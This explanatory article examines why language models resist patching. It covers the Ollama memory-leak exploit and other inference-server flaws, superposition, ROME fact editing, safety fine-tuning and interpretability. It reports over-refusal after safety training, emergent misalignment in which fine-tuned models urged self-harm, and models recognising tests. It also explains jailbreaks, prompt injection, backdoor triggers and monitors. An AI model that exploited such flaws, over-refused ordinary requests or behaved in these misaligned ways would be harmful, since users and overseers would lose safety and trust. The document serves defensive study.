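# Why large language models are hard to patch, and how open weights complicate updates

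## What is a patch, and what would one be for a language model?

A patch is a small change to software, meant to remove one known flaw and leave everything else as it was. Many of the flaws that matter most are vulnerabilities, which someone can exploit to make a system cause harm or break its rules. Software companies issue patches constantly, and many computers install them overnight.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is software too, but programmers wrote only a small part of it. The rest is a huge set of numbers that a computer produced by training on text. When a model misbehaves, usually no single number is wrong. Developers have other ways to deal with the flaw, but few are patches in the ordinary sense. Getting a fix to the people who need it is a separate problem, and how hard that is depends on who holds the numbers.

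### An ordinary fix, from start to finish

A recent bug in Ollama shows the normal process working, more or less. Ollama is a free program that lets people run language models on their own machines. It loads models from GGUF files, which begin with a description of their contents, including how many numbers each block of data holds. The bug was that Ollama did not check this description against the data.

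Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a write-up by the security company that found the flaw, describes how an attacker can exploit it with three requests and no password. The attacker uploads a file that declares a million numbers in a block but supplies only a fraction of them. When Ollama converts the block from one number format to another, it reads past the end of the data into adjacent memory and saves everything it read as a new model. Most conversions would garble the stolen data, so the attacker requests one that loses nothing. The last request sends the new model to the attacker's server. The stolen data can include other users' conversations and the secret keys to other services.

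Finding the faulty code meant tracing those requests through the program to a single function, where a loop ran for as many steps as the file declared. Go, the language Ollama is written in, normally halts a program that tries to access memory outside its data, but this was the only place where the developers had bypassed that protection. The fix was a small check that, according to Cyera's advisory to users, compares the declared count with the actual size of the data before the loop begins.

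Cyera reported the flaw on February 2, 2026. On February 25, Ollama's developers replied with a proposed fix, and Cyera's researcher confirmed the same day that it was valid. Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1. GitLab's database of known flaws in software components lists a one-line remedy, which is to upgrade to that version or a later one.

Telling people about the flaw took longer. The researcher warned Ollama in February that users would have no reason to hurry to install a release that came without a security notice. Security teams look up flaws by their number in a shared public catalogue. This flaw got its entry, CVE-2026-7482, only on May 1, after a request in March had failed to produce one.

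Installation was then up to whoever ran each copy. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, and says that Ollama accepts connections from anywhere by default. *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that the default allows connections only from the same machine, but that many operators change the setting. The two sources therefore disagree about whether people who kept the default settings were exposed.

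The updater can also be faulty. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) described a separate flaw in Ollama's Windows version, which did not check the digital signature on the updates it downloaded. An attacker who controlled the update server's replies could therefore install their own program. No fix existed when the report came out in May, and the interim advice was to turn off automatic updates, which would normally deliver the fix.

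### Weights, and who holds them

A GGUF file contains a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The file stores them in large grids, often using two or four bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, and many models are far larger.

When a user types a question, software cuts the text into short pieces, turns each piece into numbers, and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a score for every possible next piece of text. The software uses the scores to pick one piece, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

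Training sets the weights, which start as random values. The computer predicts the next piece of some real text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and longest round, called pre-training, gives the model its general grasp of language and facts. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, and much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage. Developers never write a rule into the weights that someone could later look up and correct.

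Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. An API-served model runs on servers its provider controls, and users reach it only by sending requests. (An API is the interface one program uses to send requests to another.) OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known models work this way. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. The Llama and Mistral models that people run in Ollama are examples.

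*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, similarly distinguishes attackers by their access to the model. Someone with query access can send inputs and study the outputs, while someone with control of the model can alter its weights and use fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Access matters for repairs too, because the provider of a model served through an API can replace the weights for all users at once, whereas holders of downloaded copies must each replace their own.

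### Flaws in the code around a model

Weights need other software to run. An inference server loads them and uses them to answer requests. A tokeniser splits the text into pieces, and a chat template arranges a conversation in the format used in training. All of this is code or close to it, so programmers can repair it in the usual way.

Ollama is an inference server, so its bug was of this type. In June 2025, a tokeniser flaw turned up in llama.cpp, another program for running models. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the flaw to a size comparison that mixed signed numbers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones. Carefully chosen text could make the program overrun its memory. Version b5721 corrected the comparison.

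Chat templates are an odder case, because the template can travel in the same file as the weights. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, defines the template as a field that sets how text is structured before processing. Some servers run this field as a small program. In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that SGLang, a popular inference server, did so without restrictions, so a victim who loaded a doctored model file could run the attacker's commands. SGLang had no patch when the report came out. Its developers merged one on April 29, and Wiz, a cloud-security company, lists version 0.5.11 as the first safe release. That version fills in templates with a component that limits what they can do, a fix that did not involve the weights. The developers of two similar programs, llama-cpp-python and vLLM, had already fixed the same kind of vulnerability.

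In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 529 such flaws, dating from January 2023 to October 2024, in 75 software projects for building and running language models. Half were in applications that use models, and another 43 percent were in software for training, managing and serving models, which the researchers call the model layer. Fixes were available for 300 of the 529. Eight percent of those fixes did not work, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred as a result. Ordinary patching is therefore less reliable than the Ollama example might suggest, although a programmer whose patch fails can reread the code and try again.

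A few cases straddle the boundary. Wang and colleagues count 28 flaws in which software trusted a model's output too readily. One, from 2023, was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data. It ran Python code that the model had written, so an attacker could word a request to make the model write malicious code. The patch added a check on the code before it runs. This protects the server but leaves the model unchanged, so the model would presumably write the same malicious code for the next person who asked in the same way.

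### Flaws in the weights

Even when the code around a model is sound, the model's own behaviour can be a weakness. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request but answer when the user sends the same request in Morse code. Vassilev and colleagues explain such cases as a mismatch between two parts of training. The model's general training included enough Morse code for it to decode the request, but its safety training never covered requests in that form.

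A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, such as a web page, that the model obeys as if its user had written it. For example, a page that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use the shorter term more broadly. They attribute the weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel, and they liken it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model takes in both as one stream of text.

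An attacker creates a backdoor deliberately, by adding examples to the training data that teach the model a hidden response to a chosen signal. The signal might be a nonsense word that makes the model comply with any request. Without that word, the model behaves normally. Vassilev and colleagues cite research on backdoors that survived later fine-tuning and others that survived additional safety training, so further training may not fix a suspect model.

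An unwanted capability is not a malfunction. A model that learned a lot of chemistry in pre-training may be able to help someone make a poison, and it would use much the same chemistry to help a student with homework. The developer would like to remove the model's ability to help with poisons without making it worse at homework.

A true patch for any of these flaws would alter the weights to remove that one behaviour without changing anything else. The main obstacle is entanglement, which means that many capabilities share the same weights, so changing one changes others. Developers often settle for a mitigation instead, which makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it.

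### How the problem looked in 2022

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked whether the customs of vulnerability disclosure would suit machine learning. Under those customs, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor, and the vendor is supposed to fix it. The brief appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and identified four differences between machine-learning vulnerabilities and traditional ones.

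They mainly argued that patches would be harder to make and would often fix only part of the flaw. Most of the evidence came from image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A faint pattern of noise can fool these programs. In one competition to fix this weakness, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 percent to 62 percent, and it needed additional training on more than a billion images. The same sort of noise still fooled it more than half the time. The brief's language-model example was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI noticed a bug and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million, but decided that the bug was not serious enough to justify the money.

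Lohn and Hoffman concluded that many systems would remain vulnerable even though their vendors knew about the flaws. A perfect fix might not exist, or it might be too expensive or reduce performance too much. A fix might also create a different vulnerability. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture can make it easier for them to make the system detect a tank that isn't there. Lohn and Hoffman compared the users of such systems to Britain's National Health Service in 2017, when the WannaCry attack hit old Windows XP machines that had a known vulnerability and no available patch.

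They also expected flaws to vary from user to user. A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so an image that unlocks one phone may not unlock another. With ordinary software, a security team can use version numbers to find the machines that have a flaw, and a digital fingerprint to check whether anyone has tampered with the patch. Neither helps much when every copy is slightly different. The same argument applies to open-weight models, which people fine-tune in many different ways.

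The remaining difference applies less well to language models. Lohn and Hoffman thought that demonstration attacks on machine learning were less useful to real attackers than ordinary attack code. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a recognition system fails if the system recognizes the launcher in a single frame taken from a bad angle. That reasoning was fair for cameras, but a jailbreak is text that anyone can paste into a chat window and reword until it works. Three years after Lohn and Hoffman's paper, Vassilev and colleagues described attack strings that people can develop on open-weight models and then use against models available only through an API.

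The brief's figures are historical, and its figure for accuracy loss comes from image systems, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a language model would lose from a fix today. Lohn and Hoffman also acknowledged that conventional flaws are not always easy to patch. They cited Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of hardware vulnerabilities whose fixes came slowly and made computers run more slowly. Security teams have therefore dealt with difficult repairs before, and most participants at a workshop that CSET held with Stanford in July 2022 wanted to try extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI.

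Still, the companies that worked on Spectre and Meltdown could distribute whatever fixes they managed to produce. A language model's developer may be unable to fix a flaw without damaging the rest of the model. Even a successful fix may not reach every copy, because people who downloaded the model may be slow to install it or may not want it.

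## Why does a flaw have no single place in the weights?

Cyera's researcher could trace the Ollama bug to one loop because programmers had written that loop to do one job. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also follow its computation, down to the last multiplication. But largely the same weights take part whether the model is translating a recipe or refusing a question about poison, so tracing a flaw rarely leads to a faulty part that developers could change on its own. This is partly because of how a model stores information, and partly because the same knowledge often serves both good and bad ends.

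### Features as directions

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each piece of text, the model keeps a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed and determine what each layer computes. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each piece separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons.

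You can draw a list of two numbers as an arrow on paper, and a longer list is an arrow in a space with more dimensions. On the standard account, each property of the text that the model represents, called a feature, has its own direction in that space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. If the text mentions a dog, the activations contain an arrow in the dog direction, and if the text is also in French, they contain the sum of the two features' arrows. A later layer can measure a feature's strength by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products.

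These readings are exact when all the directions are at right angles to one another. But a space has room for only as many such directions as it has dimensions, which is two for a sheet of paper and a few thousand for a typical model. A model trained on much of the internet has to represent far more things than that.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze a set of features through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and then to rebuild the originals. When each feature was rarely present, the networks fitted in more features than the layer had dimensions. They gave each feature a direction and spaced the directions out in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The researchers called this superposition. It causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up some of any other feature whose direction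 overlaps with it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how interference in such toy networks goes from slight to substantial as the features are packed more heavily.

An example with two features on a single line shows why training can produce this arrangement. Let "mentions a dog" be +1 and "is written in French" be −1. A neuron that ignores negative numbers detects the dog, and another that flips the sign first detects the French. Both work perfectly unless a French text mentions a dog, in which case the two values cancel and neither feature is detected. If both features are rare, this hardly ever happens, so it adds little to the average error, which is all that training reduces. Shi and colleagues report that in this set-up the share of each feature that the network fails to recover shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. A readout that can only multiply and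 add, without the step that ignores negative numbers, always misses at least half of the variation.

That limit matters for repairs because deleting a direction also uses only multiplication and addition. On the line, deleting the dog direction also deletes the French direction, even though the model can nearly always distinguish the two.

### What deleting one feature does to another

A less drastic example uses two dimensions, with feature A as (1, 0) and feature B as (0.6, 0.8), both arrows of length 1. A signal that carries only B is (0.6, 0.8). Reading B from it gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, which is correct. Reading A gives 0.6 even though A is absent, because the two directions overlap.

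Suppose A is part of a flaw, and a developer deletes direction A by removing whatever lies along it. The signal that carried only B becomes (0, 0.8), and the reading of B falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This edit could be as small as setting to zero the one weight that passes the first value to the next layer, but that weight carried part of B as well as all of A.

The effect on B depends on the later layers. If they treat any reading above 0.5 as a yes, the model keeps B. If the threshold is 0.7, the model loses B completely, and a developer who tested only for A would not notice.

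The loss equals the square of the overlap, so deleting a feature hardly affects another that is almost at right angles to it. With an overlap of 0.1, B loses only 1 percent. But a behaviour rarely corresponds to a single direction. Deleting 30 directions, all at right angles to one another and each overlapping B by 0.1, would remove 30 percent of B.

A more careful edit can remove A without changing B. The developer measures A along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to B, and scales the result so that A alone measures 1. A signal containing only B then measures 0, so the edit leaves it unchanged. This works for two features in two dimensions, but it fails if there is a third feature C at (−0.6, 0.8). A signal containing only C measures −1.2, so the edit subtracts −1.2 units of A and turns the signal into (0.6, 0.8), which is B.

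Further training carries a similar risk because it adjusts many shared weights at once. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Real models are far messier than these examples. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear which of its findings carry over to real networks, and researchers still disagree about how much superposition those networks contain.

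### Knowledge with two uses

Even if a model had room for every feature at right angles to the others, developers could not remove its ability to attack software and keep its ability to defend it. With the Ollama bug, attackers and defenders both needed to understand how a false count in a file could expose the server's memory. Their work differs only in the last step, when the attacker writes such a file and the defender adds a check. Even that step overlaps, because defenders also build working attacks to prove that a bug is real and to test the fix.

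This entanglement is in the subject matter, and a bigger model does not remove it. Extra dimensions leave more room between directions, but they don't separate an attacker's understanding of memory errors from a defender's. The difference is who is asking and why, which a model can only infer from the conversation, and an attacker can lie about both.

Harmful and honest uses overlap more in some subjects than in others. Detailed instructions for making one particular poison have few honest uses, so a developer might lose little by removing them. But skill at spotting mistakes in code is much of what people pay for in a programming assistant. A company could offer the full skill only to customers it trusts, but training a separate model for each group of users is very expensive. This is one reason some researchers are trying to build models with removable parts.

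Prompt injection is similar. When an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, it uses the same ability that lets it follow its owner's instructions. Removing that ability would stop the attacks but also make the assistant useless.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, might seem more likely to have a specific location in the weights. By 2022, researchers had used a method called causal tracing to look for such locations and choose which layers to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing a fact's location helped in editing it.

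Causal tracing starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly. In one example, the model had to name the city where the Space Needle is, and gave "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 percent. When the researchers reran the prompt with random noise added to the numbers that represent the landmark's name, the probability dropped to 0.1 percent. They then repeated the noisy run while copying in the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run. If the probability recovers, those layers carried the fact.

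Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and tried to replace each with a false one by editing a single layer. They mainly used ROME, which makes a mathematically simple "rank-one" change to one grid of weights. The tracing results barely predicted how well an edit at a given layer would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to overwrite (the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

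ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so the variation between layers must have come mostly from the last layer. That may have left little for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, the closest of these to removing a flaw. Across these tests, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

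The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, the original information may still be in the weights after a successful edit. That hardly matters when correcting a wrong date, but it matters a great deal when removing dangerous knowledge, because a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

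The study is old and narrow. It used short English prompts about simple facts, and GPT-J is tiny by today's standards. Hase and colleagues warned that other kinds of knowledge might behave differently, and they thought a better understanding of models would probably help with editing eventually. Still, a jailbreak is much less well defined than a fact about a city, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier to locate in the weights.

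### How much of a model researchers can read

Some early researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, hoped that individual neurons would stand for recognisable things, but many neurons seemed not to. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation, and researchers built tools to undo it. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each direction would be one feature.

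By 2025, much of the confidence in these maps had gone. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. They also point out that a model may not use a feature that is easy to describe. Editing an unused feature would not change the model's behavior.

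In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons had never been badly tangled, though he had helped to establish the older view. When he looked again at the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of its "neuron poles" (roughly, a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. He thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons branching out as they learn. One that began by detecting the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

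His earlier project, at OpenAI in 2023, had found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against comparing the two figures directly. Hindustan Times gives a new estimate for GPT-2 XL of about 70 percent, from a random sample of 500 neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was unconvinced. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

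For repairs, the angle between two features matters more than how many features a neuron responds to. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that a neuron can respond to several things without any superposition. For example, features at (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are at right angles, so deleting one leaves the other intact, even though both neurons respond to both features. Switching off a neuron that responds to only one thing can still do unintended damage. If the network uses a neuron that detects V shapes to recognise both cats and cars, switching it off harms both. Even if Cammarata is right about the neurons, developers would still face entanglement, though they would have a better idea of what an edit might break.

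A complete explanation of a model may be harder to reach than a good one. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries a harmless-looking neuron could do something quite different in combination with another. His team had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could tackle directly and measure its progress on.

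Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how these interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. As of December 2026, the team puts more weight on research that could help safety work within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These monitors are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

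Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of these tools, the J++ lens. It estimates which concepts a model is representing partway through its layers by calculating how small changes there would affect later results. In the researchers' tests, it detected the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Its readings can help investigators work out why a model misbehaved, but they do not show which weights to change or what else those changes would affect.

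### Flaws that do have a place

Some faults are quite local. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model, without the usual training. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that Astra changed about 0.016 percent of the weights. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

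The process resembled ordinary debugging. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, the model repeated itself until it reached its length limit in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Astra could inspect the weights and run practice problems a limited number of times. It found that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 were writing a direction associated with the repetition into the activations, and it weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights in those layers. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the limit fell from 93 to 33.1 percent. Scores on an easier maths test and on a test of following instructions also rose, probably because repetition had been lowering those scores too.

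The gain is less impressive than it looks, because changing a setting helps about as much as changing the weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored between 44 and 52 percent with its long-form "thinking" mode off, which is the default. Astra also edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, but raised its score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. The MIT team concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability a model already has, but cannot necessarily create one it lacks.

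Researchers can sometimes find a useful direction in a model's activations without understanding the mechanism behind it. They average the activations in each of two kinds of situation and subtract one average from the other. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that could often recognise when it was being tested. This simple method gave the researchers a way to influence that awareness, where ambitious reverse-engineering had not helped.

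A small edit may therefore fix a fault when a few components produce it and little else depends on them. Looping fits this description well and is easy to test for, because a computer can count the answers that hit the limit. Prompt injection is a much worse candidate. To resist it, a model would have to separate instructions from data, which it never properly learned to do, and the Gemma result suggests that small edits are poor at adding what is missing. Dangerous knowledge is already in the model, so an edit could delete it, but the deletion may also remove useful skills, and an edit that appears to work may only have overridden the knowledge. The faults also differ in how completely they need to be fixed. Astra's edit was a clear improvement even though it left a third of the answers looping, but a jailbreak that succeeds on a third of attempts is still usable by an attacker.

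## What happens when developers change the weights to remove a flaw?

GPT-6 Astra could reduce the looping in a small model because a few components caused it, but most flaws involve more components. The main ways to change the weights are to retrain the model from scratch, fine-tune it on examples of the flaw, edit a few weights directly, or train it to forget something. All four have worked on some flaws, but they also change things the developer meant to leave alone.

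### Training again from the start

Retraining is the cleanest repair in principle. The developer removes the documents that taught the model the unwanted behaviour, resets the weights to random values and repeats the whole of training. Nobody has to find the flaw in the old weights, because the developer discards them. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on stopping models from recommending software packages that don't exist, describes the ideal as "exact unlearning", after which a model behaves as if it had never seen the data. That requires full retraining, which the paper calls intractable at scale. OpenAI declined to pay for retraining when it found the bug in GPT-3, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) still describes retraining as typically too expensive for updating a model.

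The developer also has to know which documents to remove. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied requests to stop a model reciting a particular song or book. A model may learn such a text partly from quotations and near-copies scattered through trillions of words of training data. Searching for shared words or exact passages, the obvious way to find these documents, often led to weak suppression. The study examined unlearning in a trained model, but a developer who retrains has to do the same search.

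Some flaws don't come from particular documents. Models' tendency to confuse instructions with data is one example, so a developer who retrained in the same way would probably get the same weakness back. The new model would also differ from the old one in many small ways, and the developer would have to train its refusals again. Retraining makes the most sense when the developer already plans to build a new model.

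### Fine-tuning on examples of the flaw

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than retraining the model from scratch. The developer collects requests that trigger the flaw, pairs each with the answer the model should have given, and briefly trains the model on the pairs. For a jailbreak, the right answer is usually a refusal. If q is the request and r the refusal, training reduces −log p(r | q), which is large when the model assigns the refusal a low probability and zero when that probability is 1.

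Nothing in that formula penalizes refusing harmless requests, so a model can lower the number by learning to refuse anything that contains an alarming word, including an ordinary programming question such as "How can I kill a Python process?" In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this over-refusal several repairs caused. Their main test model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, complied with 24 percent of jailbreak attempts and refused 8 percent of the harmless requests in one test set. Training it away from harmful answers cut the jailbreak rate to about 12 percent, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 35 percent and its conversation score fell from 6.0 to 4.0 out of 10.

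Their own method, SafePatching, comes closer to a patch in the ordinary sense. The researchers trained two copies of the model, one to avoid harmful answers and the other to refuse less. They subtracted the original weights from each copy to get two sets of changes. They then dropped part of each set at random, limited conflicts between the two sets over the most important weights, and added the remainder to the original model. The jailbreak rate fell to 7.25 percent, refusals of harmless requests fell to 3.3 percent, and conversation improved very slightly. On harmful requests left out of training, the jailbreak rate was 7.5 percent, so the model had not just memorised the examples. This is a good result for a small model from 2023, but by the definitions used here it is still a mitigation, because an attacker who can keep trying will get through.

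### When narrow training has broad effects

Unlike over-refusal, emergent misalignment affects behavior far from the subject of the training. Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the security hole. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

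The experiment had two controls. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did one trained on the insecure answers when the researchers reworded the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The implied intention therefore seemed to matter more than the code. Later work made the second result less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated that control with GPT-4.1 and got misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when they put ordinary questions in a similar classroom setting.

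The original 20 percent rate also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, comparing a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. Only two models became clearly worse in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller open-weight models on 13 sets of bad training data and found no clear link between the effect and model size. They scored each model by its rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest rise possible, so a model that went from misbehaving 20 percent of the time to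 60 percent would score 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

These results come from different training data, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, although it did make the models more discriminatory. Fine-tuning on bad advice often causes more misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), bad medical, financial and sports advice led to misaligned answers at rates of 27, 35 and 27 percent.

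The two newest models in the Domingues study were the least affected, which might mean that developers have become better at preventing this. But the researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additions to some of the weight matrices, and in Qwen3.8-27B it left an important part of most layers untouched. That model's near-zero score may only reflect how little the training changed it.

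Some of the effect may also come from general damage to the model. Coherence fell in all eight models, and Ministral, the worst affected, lost almost seven points on tests of ability. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports misalignment rates of about 5 percent after training on harmless material about aesthetic and scatological tastes, close to a rate reported elsewhere for training on malicious code.

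A safety fix normally trains a model on good answers, and the secure-code control shows that narrow training on good answers need not cause these problems. But if some of the answers in a repair set are subtly wrong, the harm may appear in unrelated subjects that nobody thought to test.

### A broad flaw that was cheap to fix

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps.

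The researchers have a plausible explanation for why so little training was enough. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that fits this account. It responded to quotations from morally dubious people, and pushing the original model along it produced misalignment. If one broad tendency drives many kinds of bad answer, a few good examples can shift them all.

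Stopping training early can also prevent a flaw with little loss of skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned the coding task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill.

Neither remedy removes the flaw completely. In the OpenAI experiment, some other kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels by the end of the repair, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a spoiled GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked it to answer as a Python string, a format resembling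 the training that had spoiled it, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. That share is small, but an untouched GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues also warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of bad behaviour.

### Editing a single fact

Direct editing has a more modest aim, usually to replace one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the editor that Hase and colleagues used in their tests of fact-tracing. ROME treats one grid of weights in an MLP, called W, as a lookup table. The grid receives a list of numbers, called the key, that represents the subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying W by the key gives a second list, called the value, which contains what that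 layer contributes about the subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs the landmark's key. It runs the name through the model after a variety of random openings and averages the results, which gives k\*. Next it searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Paris" while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Only then does it change the weights, using this formula:

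W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how heavily keys from ordinary text, here a sample of Wikipedia, use each direction. The change is called rank-one because it is built from two lists of numbers, although it can alter every weight in the grid. It ensures that k\* now produces v\*, and of all the changes to W that would do so, it alters the outputs for the sampled keys least.

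But it does disturb other keys. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction as the edited fact's output, and its share of the change is

(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix (ordinary text uses all directions equally) and every key has length 1, so the share is the overlap between the two keys. If the Space Needle's key is (0.8, 0.6) and another landmark's key is (0, 1), the overlap is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the other landmark receives 60 percent of the change meant for the Space Needle. Whether the model now places that landmark in Paris too depends on the later layers.

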